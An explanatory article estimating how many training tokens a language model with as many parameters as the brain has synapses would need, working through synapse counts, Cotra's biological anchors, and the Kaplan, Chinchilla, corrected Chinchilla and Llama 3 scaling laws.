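# Training Data Needed for a Brain-Scale AI Model, Compared with the Data Available

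## What a brain-scale model is and why its data needs matter

A brain-scale model is a hypothetical artificial neural network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human brain has synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes signals to another. Published estimates of the synapse count range from about 10^14 (a hundred trillion) to 10^15 (a thousand trillion). AI forecasters use this figure because the brain is their best example of general intelligence, so its size gives at least a hint of how big an equally capable AI might be. A bigger network needs more training examples to make good use of its capacity, and for a network that learns from text, the supply of human writing is limited.

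### Parameters, tokens and compute

A neural network turns its input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, and N is the number of parameters. Training adjusts them, but they stay fixed when the finished model is in use. A language model takes in text as tokens, units of about 0.8 of an English word. At each position in a training text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the true next token more probable.

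The loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. It is usually measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A model that always assigned the correct token a probability of one in four would have a loss of about 1.39.

Training tokens (D) are all the tokens processed in training, including repeats, while unique tokens (U) count each stretch of text only once. An epoch is one full pass through the training set, so training for four epochs on the same text makes D four times U.

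Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training. For each token, each parameter requires about two operations in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and about four in the backward pass, which calculates the adjustments. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes C ≈ 6 × N × D operations.

A toy model with one million parameters might have a training set of five million unique tokens, about four million words. Four epochs make 20 million training tokens, or 20 per parameter. The compute is six times the parameters times the training tokens, so 6 × 10^6 × 2 × 10^7, or 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP, which a single data-centre chip of 2020 could in principle perform in about a second. The same formula works for much larger models. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) gives GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, as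 1.75 × 10^11 parameters, 3 × 10^11 tokens and 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula gives almost the same compute, 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

With a fixed compute budget, a developer who trains a larger model must train it on fewer tokens. The compute-optimal split between model size and training data gives the lowest loss. The best-known rule for this split, from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments of 2022, is about 20 tokens per parameter.

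### Where the brain comes in

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil made well-known forecasts of when affordable hardware would match the brain's processing power. Several writers estimated that power by multiplying a synapse count by a firing rate, but their synapse counts differed tenfold. Ralph Merkle used 10^15 in 1989, and Kurzweil used 10^14 ten years later.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviewed this literature for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. That estimate covers only running such a system. Training it requires data and vastly more computation than a single use.

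In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated the compute needed to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. Several of the report's hypotheses are based on the brain, and the ones to which Cotra gave most weight require a parameter count.

Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10^15 FLOP per second. She raised it tenfold, to 10^16, for a transformative model because the network designs of 2020 seemed crude compared with the brain. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and Cotra estimated that a model working at human speed would need to run between 0.1 and 10 times a second. Synapses in the brain pass a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second; people speak about 2.5 words a second and read about 4; and human reaction times of 100 to 250 milliseconds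 would require 4 to 10 runs a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. Dividing 10^16 by that range gives 10^13 to 10^17 parameters.

Cotra divided by about 30, which is a little above the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, to get a central value of about 3 × 10^14. She chose this divisor because she expected researchers to use fewer parameters where they could, since fewer parameters need less data.

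The round figure of 10^15 is the top of the usual range for synapses and about three times Cotra's central estimate. Her derivation uses synapses only in one of three arguments about speed, and she remarks afterwards that her answer came out slightly below the brain's synapse count. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the plausible range of her calculation spans four orders of magnitude, so her answer could easily have come out differently. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* started from Carlsmith's range for the brain, assumed 10 FLOP per parameter, and arrived at 10^12 to 10^16 parameters.

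Cotra's framework treats compute as the key bottleneck, according to a guide to the report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that John Crox checked the forecast in 2025 against five years of data and found that Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. The faster compute grows, the sooner a developer could have enough compute to train a brain-scale model, and the sooner the supply of data becomes the bottleneck.

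### How many synapses there are

Nobody has counted the synapses in a whole human brain. Existing estimates come from scaling up counts in small samples or from multiplying a number of neurons by an average number of synapses per neuron.

The most careful sampling of synapses is in the neocortex, the folded outer sheet that makes up most of the brain's volume. For *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001), anatomists estimated the volume of four cortical regions in the autopsied brains of five young men and counted stained synapses in small blocks of each region under an electron microscope. Multiplying density by volume gave an average of 164 trillion synapses per neocortex (1.64 × 10^14), with a spread between brains of about 17 percent. To check whether synapses decay between death and preservation, the team also kept the brains of a dog, a cow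 and three pigs under mortuary-like conditions for two days, and found an apparent loss of 3.9 percent that was not statistically significant. A later review, *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003), gives a similar total, about 1.5 × 10^14.

Estimating the whole brain's synapse count from the neocortex's requires a guess. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* starts from a slightly lower figure for the neocortex, 1.4 × 10^14 synapses, and notes that the neocortex has about 80 percent of the brain's volume but uses 44 percent of its energy. If the neocortex's share of synapses is close to either of these shares, the whole brain has 1.3 to 2.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex, or 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14.

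The figure of 10^15 is the top of a range calculated from the number of synapses per neuron. A standard neuroscience textbook, quoted by Carlsmith, gives an average of 1,000 to 10,000, and multiplying by 100 billion neurons yields 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Both factors are uncertain. In *On human nanoscale synaptome*, Nowinski (2024) found published neuron counts for the whole brain as low as 30 billion, and one study of a tiny piece of cortex that averaged almost 30,000 synapses per neuron. He also halves the product, reasoning that every synapse joins two neurons and would otherwise be counted twice. His lowest inputs give 1.5 × 10^13 synapses, and his highest give 2.1 × 10^15.

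Even direct imaging does not settle the number of synapses in the human brain. Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) mapped a cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex, and Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* reports about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses in it. That is about 9,400 synapses per neuron, near the top of the textbook range. Yet the synapse density is less than a quarter of the 660 million per cubic millimetre that *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* assumes for the cortex as a whole. Neuron counts also vary between studies and between people. Three studies summarised in *The uniqueness of the human brain* found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion cortical neurons, and each found individuals who differed by a factor of two or more.

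The strongest reason to doubt that an adult brain has 10^15 synapses is the cerebellum, the dense structure at the back of the brain. According to BioNumbers, a database of biological quantities, the cerebellum holds 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons in a tenth of the brain's mass. Most of these are granule cells, which have only a handful of synapses each, so a cortical average of 10,000 cannot apply to them. An adult total in the low hundreds of trillions fits the measurements better. Young children may have more synapses than adults. AI Impacts quotes, second-hand, an estimate of 10^15 at the age of three, falling to between 1 and 5 × 10^14 in adults.

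### Is a synapse worth one parameter?

A signal arriving at a synapse raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving cell. Neuroscientists summarise the size of this effect as a synaptic weight, which changes with experience. Connections in an artificial network also have weights, which multiply the signals passing through them and change during training. Brains and artificial networks both learn largely by adjusting the strengths of their connections, and this similarity is almost the only argument for counting one synapse as one parameter.

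A synapse may be equivalent to less than one parameter because it may store less information, though this depends on how many bits a parameter needs. The estimates Carlsmith collects include one of at least 4.7 bits per synapse and others from 0.25 to 5 bits, and one suggests that some synapses have as few as two distinguishable strengths. Developers commonly store a parameter as a 16-bit number, so 10^15 synapses of 4.7 bits would fill only about 3 × 10^14 parameters. But the 16-bit format overstates how much information a parameter holds, since engineers can often round a finished model's parameters to 8 or even 4 bits with little harm. A 4-bit parameter holds about as much as a 4.7-bit synapse.

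Real synapses and neurons are also more complicated than a model with one weight per synapse. Synapses release their chemicals at random, with probabilities that vary from one synapse to the next, and the effect of a signal rises and fades over milliseconds. Neurons have internal state, such as ion channels whose properties shift with activity, and their branches may combine inputs in complicated ways. Carlsmith discusses these details at length because they could raise the number of operations needed to imitate a brain. They affect the number of parameters less. A hundred extra adjustable settings for each of 86 billion neurons would add 8.6 × 10^12 parameters, less than a tenth of even the low synapse count. Extra settings would change the total much only if they were at the synapses. If experience separately tuned three quantities at each synapse, 10^14 synapses would correspond to 3 ×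 10^14 parameters.

A language model may not need the equivalent of a whole brain. The usual candidate for removal is the cerebellum, which is best known for helping to coordinate movement and contains four-fifths of the brain's neurons. Removing it would eliminate a much smaller share of the synapses, because most of its neurons have few synapses each. (Its Purkinje cells have up to 200,000 each but are comparatively rare.) A larger reduction in synapses would have to come from the neocortex, much of which deals with vision, touch and movement. If a tenth of the neocortex were enough for language, the model would have about 1.6 × 10^13 parameters. It is doubtful that language can be separated this cleanly, though, because people understand words partly through what they have seen and done.

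*Fermi estimate of future training runs* gives two further considerations that point in opposite directions. The human genome holds only about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, far too few for evolution to have tuned each of the brain's 10^14 synapses individually, so a much smaller model might do as well. But every neuron uses energy and adds weight to an animal, while a long evolutionary search does neither, so brains may be unusually compact for what they do.

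the harder to quantify, but the page does attach a number to it: if the brain counts as a fully trained network, a compute-optimal model with the same loss has to be about twice as large. The genome argument has a gap as well. It limits what a person inherits, and says little about how much a lifetime of learning writes into the synapses afterwards.

One hypothesis in Cotra's report sets the model's parameter count near the size of the human genome in bytes. Under the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, such a model would need only 1.5 × 10^10 tokens, fewer than GPT-3 used. There is little reason to apply the rule here, though, because a network that did as much computation as a brain with so few parameters would be very different from the networks the rule was derived from.

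Carlsmith offers an analogy that applies to parameters as well as operations. Counting the bricks in the only existing bridge shows how many are enough to build one, but not the minimum needed. A builder with enough bricks must also know how to put them together. Similarly, biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but as of Carlsmith's report nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations.

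### The question in numbers

10^15 parameters times 20 tokens is 2 × 10^16 tokens, so do they exist?

That is about 67,000 times what GPT-3 trained on. At Cotra's figure of four words a second, one person reading without a break would need roughly 130 million years to get through it, and people plainly learn from far less. The answer depends heavily on which parameter count one starts from:

| Basis for the parameter count | Parameters (N) | Training tokens at 20 per parameter (D) | Training compute (6ND) |
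|---|---|---|---|
| Low synapse estimate | 10^14 | 2 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Cotra's central estimate | 3 × 10^14 | 6 × 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^31 FLOP |
| High synapse estimate | 10^15 | 2 × 10^16 | 1.2 × 10^32 FLOP |

Starting from 10^14 synapses cuts the data needed tenfold and the compute a hundredfold, because N and D both shrink tenfold. Cotra's report predates the 20-to-1 rule and uses its own data formula, so the 6 × 10^15 tokens in the middle row come from applying the later rule to her model, not from her report.

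## What the original scaling laws imply for 10^15 parameters

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to many training runs and use to predict a model's loss from its size and amount of training data. Developers of large language models have worked mainly from two such laws, published by OpenAI in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022. For a model of about a billion parameters, the two laws give similar ratios, roughly 15 and 20 tokens per parameter respectively. They differ in how fast the data should grow with model size, and at 10^15 parameters the amounts of data they recommend differ by a factor of about 7,000.

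### The laws of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers, the network design behind nearly all large language models. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and they trained them on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The loss fell smoothly as either the model or the dataset grew, and one formula described both trends:

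L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

The fitted constants are α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c = 1.8 × 10^13. A larger model shrinks the first term in the brackets and more data shrinks the second, so increasing only one soon stops helping.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated how much data is needed to limit overfitting, which happens when a model learns quirks of its training text that do not carry over to new text. They found that to keep overfitting from raising the loss by more than 0.02, a model with N parameters needs at least 5,000 × N^0.74 training tokens. Two runs that start from different random numbers differ in loss by about this much. At 10^15 parameters, the formula gives 6 × 10^14 tokens, or 0.6 per parameter.

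The other answer assumes a fixed compute budget. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concludes that a developer with such a budget should train a very large model and stop long before it has finished improving. With ten times the compute, the model should grow 5.5 times and the data only 1.8 times. The fitted rules are N = 1.3 × 10^9 × C^0.73 for parameters and D = 2 × 10^10 × C^0.27 for training tokens, where C is compute in units of 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Setting N to 10^15 gives a C of about 1.2 × 10^8 and a D of 3 × 10^12 tokens. This is only ten times as many tokens as GPT-3 used, for a model nearly 6,000 times as large.

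*Fermi estimate of future training runs* uses a third method, which holds N × D fixed and finds the split between N and D that minimizes L(N, D). With the constants above, this gives 1.9 × 10^14 tokens for 10^15 parameters. The stated reason for preferring this method is that L(N, D) should stay more accurate for very large models than the separate law for compute.

A single set of experiments yields three figures spread over a factor of 200, and the lowest is incompatible with the highest. A developer who followed the compute rule would use so little data that the model would overfit badly, even without repeating any tokens. Kaplan and colleagues noticed this contradiction. They calculated that their trends intersect at around 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and wrote that the laws must break down at or before that point. A brain-scale model would have a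 thousand times as many parameters. Their formula also allows loss to fall toward zero as parameters and data increase. For 10^15 parameters and unlimited data, it predicts a loss of about 0.81, less than half the 1.7 that they tentatively suggested as the irreducible unpredictability of English text.

This caused little concern in 2020 because no model was near the collision point. The laws guided the training of GPT-3, and for the next two years developers trained most of the largest models on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

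### Cotra's data formula

Cotra wrote her report in the same year, and she too made data grow as a power of the parameter count. Her formula for the cost of training is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here P is the number of parameters and K × P^α is the number of data points. F is the compute the model uses per "subjective second", the time in which it handles as much data as a person does in one second. For text, a subjective second covers three or four words. H is the effective horizon, the length of one data point in subjective seconds. It is roughly how much the model has to do before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. For a model that answers customer-service calls, Cotra put H between one token and the length of a call. For abilities such as learning a new profession, it could be years. She named H as her biggest source of uncertainty.

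Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis has a median training compute of 10^31 FLOP. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, that is 10^15 subjective seconds of training, or about 4.4 × 10^15 tokens at three or four words a second. Her central model has 3 × 10^14 parameters, which gives about 15 tokens per parameter. In her scaling law, data grows as the number of parameters to the power α, and a comment under an Epoch AI researcher's post, *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, puts her α at 0.8. With that exponent, a model of 10^15 parameters needs 2.6 times as much data as her central model, or about 1.1 × 10^16 tokens.

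This is close to what the rule of 20 gives, but mostly by luck, because it depends on the median short horizon of 32 subjective seconds. The formula gives a data requirement 32 times smaller with a one-second horizon, and a thousand times larger with her median medium horizon of nearly nine hours. Most of the data at that longer horizon would not be text, because a data point hours long is a record of a model attempting a task.

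The post is more about α, the exponent relating data to model size. Its measured value varies widely between kinds of task, and even OpenAI's careful experiments on language turned out wrong. The author still thinks it more likely than not that data should grow in proportion to model size (α = 1), partly because theory predicts this for some simple networks and partly because DeepMind found it in 2022. Raising α from 0.8 to 1 only quadruples the data requirement for a model a thousand times larger than the ones in the fit.

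DeepMind's result raised the estimated cost of training in forecasts like Cotra's, even though it meant that developers could get a better model from the same budget, which ought to bring powerful AI closer. Cotra's method fixes the size of the model in advance, by reference to the brain, and a model of that size now needed more data and so more compute.

### DeepMind's three methods

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) used three methods to estimate the best split between model size and data. The study trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

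In the first method, researchers trained models of various sizes, up to 10 billion parameters, for four different lengths of time each, the longest 16 times the shortest. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size and token count. A straight line fitted to these points on a logarithmic plot showed that the best model size and the best number of tokens both grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

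The second method used nine fixed compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, with models of many sizes trained at each. At a given budget, the smallest models have too little capacity and the largest see too little data, so the loss is lowest somewhere in between. A parabola fitted to the results for each budget gave the best model size. By this method, the best model size grew as C^0.49 and the number of training tokens as C^0.51, where C is compute. Repeating the analysis on a different web dataset and on computer code gave exponents for model size of 0.50 and 0.53, respectively.

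The third method fitted a formula for the loss to all the runs at once. It gave exponents of 0.46 for model size and 0.54 for tokens, compared with OpenAI's 0.73 and 0.27.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference between OpenAI's and DeepMind's results mainly to the learning rate, which sets how much training changes the parameters at each step. Developers lower it during a run so that the last adjustments are small. OpenAI used one learning-rate schedule for all its models and measured the loss at intermediate points, when the adjustments were still large. The loss at such a point is higher than it would be if the run had been planned to end there. This made short training look worse than it is and distorted the estimate of how model size should grow with compute. In DeepMind's first method, the lowest loss for each amount of compute always came from the last 15 percent of a run,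 as we would expect if this explanation is right. OpenAI's models were also smaller. Many had fewer than 100 million parameters, whereas most of DeepMind's had more than 500 million.

Two direct tests supported the newer law. For 10^21 FLOP, the optimal model size was 4.7 billion parameters under OpenAI's law and 2.9 billion under DeepMind's first method. DeepMind trained models of about both sizes, and the smaller one reached a lower loss. The larger test compared Chinchilla with DeepMind's existing model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute but had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It scored 67.6 percent on a broad set of exam questions, against 60.0 percent for Gopher, and did better on nearly every other test.

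The rule is optimal only for training, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, and leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards.

### Deriving the optimal split

The formula in DeepMind's third method is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody could always guess the next word. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only D tokens. With the compute C = 6ND fixed, choosing N also determines D, as C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula leaves a function of N alone:

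L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N rises the second term falls and the third rises. Setting the derivative to zero and simplifying gives the condition for the lowest loss:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

In words, the best split is the one at which one percent more parameters would reduce the loss by as much as one percent more tokens. If they differed, a developer could move compute from one to the other and come out ahead. Solving for D gives the number of tokens for a model of any size:

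D = (βB/αA)^(1/β) × N^(α/β)

The amount of data needed at brain scale depends on the ratio α/β. If the two exponents are equal, D is proportional to N, so models of every size need the same number of tokens per parameter. If α is larger than β, the number of tokens needed per parameter grows without limit as models get bigger.

Hoffmann and colleagues published the values A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, the formula for the number of training tokens becomes 0.52 × N^1.214. For N = 10^15, that is 0.52 × 1.64 × 10^18, or 8.5 × 10^17 tokens. This is 850 tokens per parameter, more than 40 times what the rule of 20 from the same paper gives.

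### Extending the tables to 10^15

The paper also has tables of the optimal number of tokens for models of up to 10^13 parameters, according to each method. By the first method, a model with 10^12 parameters needs 21.2 trillion tokens and one with 10^13 needs 216.2 trillion, 10.2 times as many. If the number of tokens grows by the same factor for each of the next two tenfold increases in parameters, a model with 10^15 parameters needs 2.2 × 10^16 tokens. The factor is slightly larger for the second method (11.0) and much larger for the third (15.1).

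| Method of Hoffmann and colleagues | Tokens at 10^13 parameters | Tokens at 10^15 parameters | Tokens per parameter at 10^15 | Compute at 10^15 (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: lowest loss along training curves | 2.2 × 10^14 | 2.2 × 10^16 | 22 | 1.3 × 10^32 FLOP |
| 2: fixed compute budgets | 2.9 × 10^14 | 3.5 × 10^16 | 35 | 2.1 × 10^32 FLOP |
| 3: fitted formula, from the paper's table | 1.4 × 10^15 | 3.3 × 10^17 | 330 | 2.0 × 10^33 FLOP |
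| 3: fitted formula, unrounded coefficients | 1.7 × 10^15 | 4.1 × 10^17 | 410 | 2.4 × 10^33 FLOP |
| 3: fitted formula, published coefficients | 3.2 × 10^15 | 8.5 × 10^17 | 850 | 5.1 × 10^33 FLOP |

The last three rows describe the same fit, so they should agree. They differ mostly because of rounding. The paper's source files give more precise exponents, 0.3392 and 0.2849, in place of 0.34 and 0.28. Using them lowers the exponent of N from 1.214 to 1.191, and at 10^15 parameters that small change halves the token count. Even the precise coefficients do not quite reproduce the table, and the paper does not explain why. For a very large model, the published coefficients therefore give a data requirement well above the one in the paper's table.

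The gap between the third method and the other two is more serious. Hoffmann and colleagues thought it came from how they had weighted the runs, but the actual cause turned out to be more mundane. Their fitting procedure gives little weight to points far from the curve, and those were mostly the runs with the least compute. They reasoned that the third method therefore relied more on the larger runs, where the best model size seemed to be growing more slowly. If that explanation were right, the third method's result would be the most worrying of the three for a brain-scale model, because it would depend most on the largest models.

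### The error in the third fit

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to repeat the third method. DeepMind had not released its data, so they recovered it from a chart in its paper. Each dot on the chart was a run, with its position showing the model size and compute and its colour showing the loss. They extracted 245 dots from the image file, dropped five outliers, and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

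Their curve fitted much better than the published one. They also found that the original paper's confidence intervals were far too narrow. The paper put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455, but by their calculation, that precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. The published fit also implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter.

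One of the DeepMind paper's lead authors then confirmed that the team had averaged the errors over all the runs when it should have added them up. This made the numbers so small that the search for the best coefficients stopped too early. Stopping early also explains the narrow intervals, because the team had estimated the uncertainty by repeating the fit on random samples of the runs, and each time the search stopped close to where it had started.

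The corrected formula is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Now α is slightly smaller than β, so larger models need slightly fewer tokens per parameter. The optimal number of tokens becomes D = 62.9 × N^0.951. This gives 20 tokens per parameter for a model with 10 billion parameters, 18 for one of Chinchilla's size, and 11.5 for one with 10^15. A brain-scale model would therefore need 1.15 × 10^16 tokens, about half the first method's estimate and one thirtieth that of the faulty third fit.

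With the correction, all three methods give between 10^16 and 4 × 10^16 tokens. This supports the rule of 20 at brain scale better than the original paper did, though the methods use the same runs, so a mistake in those runs would affect all three. The new exponents are also less certain than they look. Besiroglu and colleagues put the exponent for model size at 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018. If the ratio is 20 tokens per parameter at 10 billion parameters, where there is data, varying the exponent over its 80 percent confidence interval gives a ratio of 4 to 33 at 10^15 parameters, or a requirement of 4 × 10^15 to 3.3 × 10^16 tokens.

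The replication has weaknesses of its own. It used little more than half of DeepMind's runs, and its loss values, read from the colours, are accurate only to within about 0.01. It also dropped five runs in which the model had less than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Their losses were up to 70 percent higher than those of other models with similar compute, and Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain why. A model of 10^15 parameters trained on 10^14 tokens would have 0.1 tokens per parameter, so a shortage of data could put it in the range where the formula is known to fail.

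### The cost in compute

Training on the first method's 2.2 × 10^16 tokens would take 1.3 × 10^32 FLOP. Chinchilla and Gopher each took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, some 200 million times less. PaLM, a 2022 Google model, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP according to Epoch AI, 50 million times less. A data centre with a million chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would need about 4,300 years to finish the training.

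The cost of the training run depends on future computing prices, which nobody can know. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020. At that price the run would cost 1.3 × 10^15 dollars, more than ten times the annual output of the world economy. It projected that a dollar would buy between 10^19 and 10^23 FLOP within 20 to 50 years, which would reduce the cost to between 13 trillion and 1.3 billion dollars. It also assumed that nobody would spend more than 100 billion dollars on one run, about the scale of the Apollo programme for a year, so a brain-scale model would be affordable only in the more optimistic half of its price range.

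"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020) implied that a model with 10^15 parameters would need only 3 × 10^12 training tokens. The run would take 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP and cost 180 billion dollars even at 2020 prices. A reader could reasonably have seen a brain-scale language model as a very large engineering project with no shortage of data. The later scaling laws of Hoffmann and colleagues made it look much harder, because they implied a shortage of both compute and text.

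### How far the extrapolation reaches

The largest model in DeepMind's fit had 16 billion parameters, and 10^15 is some 60,000 times as many. The gap in compute is even larger. The budgets in the second method went up to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and the law held when DeepMind tested it by training Chinchilla with about 200 times that budget. A brain-scale model would need 200 million times as much compute as Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues warned of significant uncertainty in extrapolating over many orders of magnitude, and noted that Chinchilla and Gopher were their only comparable runs at large scale.

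"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" also reports a sign that the trend was not straight. Lines fitted separately to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of the best runs had different slopes, and the best model size grew more slowly with compute at the top of the range than at the bottom. The paper leaves this curvature out of its model but notes that even smaller models might be optimal for large budgets. A model of a given size should then get more compute, and therefore more data. If the curvature continued, a brain-scale model would need more than 20 tokens per parameter, perhaps many more. Small changes in the slope have a large effect at this scale. Starting from 20 tokens per parameter at 10 billion parameters, lowering the exponent that relates model size to compute from 0.50 to 0.49 raises the token count at 10^15 parameters by about 60 percent, and lowering it to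 0.46 raises it more than sevenfold. Such slopes are easy to get wrong, as the learning-rate problem in the 2020 experiments showed.

With 10^15 parameters and 1.15 × 10^16 tokens, the corrected formula's penalties for limited parameters and limited data add up to less than 0.006, compared with about 0.16 for Chinchilla. The model would have removed nearly all the error that more parameters and data can remove, leaving mostly E, the unpredictability of the text. But the standard error of E is 0.03, five times the remaining penalty. At this scale, the fit cannot distinguish a model that has almost finished learning from text from one that still has some way to go. It also doesn't show what a person would notice if the loss fell by another 0.01.

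Suppose a developer with 10^14 tokens trains a model of 10^15 parameters on them. Under the corrected formula, the model's loss would be about 0.019 above E, compared with 0.006 if it were trained on the full 2 × 10^16 tokens. Judging by the five discarded runs, the loss with 10^14 tokens could be a good deal worse. A model of 3.3 × 10^13 parameters could reach the same 0.019 with a seventh of the compute, but it would need 4.5 × 10^14 tokens, more than the developer has. The rule of 20 gives the model size and token count that reach a given loss with the least compute when text is unlimited. A developer with compute to spare and no more text may do better with a larger model than the rule recommends.

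All these figures assume that no text is repeated, because in the runs DeepMind used to fit its scaling laws, no model trained on its dataset more than once. (Chinchilla itself went through its Wikipedia articles about 3.4 times, but they were one percent of its training text.) The 2 × 10^16 training tokens must therefore all be unique, unless repeated tokens turn out to help too. The laws also assume dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

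## How later fits and sparse models change the ratio

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter comes from one laboratory's text, tokenizer and network design. Other teams have since repeated the fit with their own and found compute-optimal ratios from about 20 to several hundred. They also disagree on whether the ratio rises or falls as models grow. Many of the largest models are now sparse, which changes how parameters should be counted in the ratio.

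The ratio is very sensitive to the fitted constants. If the exponents α and β in the Chinchilla formula are equal, the compute-optimal D/N is (B/A)^(1/α), where A and B set the size of the penalties for limited parameters and limited data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that with α near 0.35, a ratio of 20 requires B to be about 2.85 times A. Doubling B/A, which different text or a different network could easily do, raises the ratio to about 145.

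### Llama 3

Meta fitted its own scaling law to choose the size of its flagship 2024 model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the team followed DeepMind's second method, using fixed compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, and extended the trend to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter, which is twice Chinchilla's ratio at about 60 times Chinchilla's compute.

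Meta's formula for the best number of training tokens is D = 0.29 × C^0.53, where C is training compute. Because the exponent is above 0.5, the ratio of tokens to parameters rises with compute, by about half for every thousandfold increase. For a model with N = 10^15 parameters, substituting C = 6ND gives 4.5 × 10^16 tokens, or 45 per parameter.

But at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the printed constants give 10.5 trillion tokens, whereas Meta predicted 16.55 trillion. Changing the exponent from 0.53 to 0.538 removes the mismatch and raises the brain-scale requirement nearly fourfold, to 1.6 × 10^17 tokens, or about 160 per parameter. Keeping 0.53 but extrapolating from Meta's 402-billion-parameter model gives 1.1 × 10^17 tokens, or about 110 per parameter.

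### What the text has to do with it

*Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) summarises a finding from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek that the better the training data, the larger the share of compute a developer should spend on model size, which means fewer tokens per parameter. This is a problem at brain scale, because a developer collecting 10^16 tokens will use up the best text long before reaching that total. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, suggests in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) that falling average quality could keep raising the ratio of tokens to parameters as datasets grow.

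The ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the tokenizer. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) varied how many bytes of text each token holds and found that the best number of bytes per parameter hardly changed. A tokenizer that packs twice as much text into each token therefore halves the number of tokens needed without reducing the amount of text. At roughly five bytes per token, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes to about 100 bytes per parameter, or 10^17 bytes for a brain-scale model.

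### Does the ratio rise or fall?

Different fits to DeepMind's original runs give different ratios. The corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues implies 11.5 tokens per parameter at 10^15 parameters. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fixes the exponents on theoretical grounds, fits only the remaining constants to 235 of DeepMind's runs, and gets 36.4 ± 2.1 tokens per parameter. If that ratio holds at every size, a brain-scale model needs 3.6 × 10^16 tokens, about three times as many as the corrected fit gives. The narrow margin of error is valid only if the fixed exponents are correct, and the answer at 10^15 parameters depends mostly on those exponents.

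*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares Transformers with a recurrent design, which carries a running memory from token to token. In its fit, the best parameter count grows as C^0.575, where C is training compute, and the token count grows as C^0.424, so the best number of tokens per parameter falls as models grow. If that number is 20 at 10 billion parameters, these exponents imply about one token per parameter at 10^15 parameters, a hundredth of the data that Meta's trend implies.

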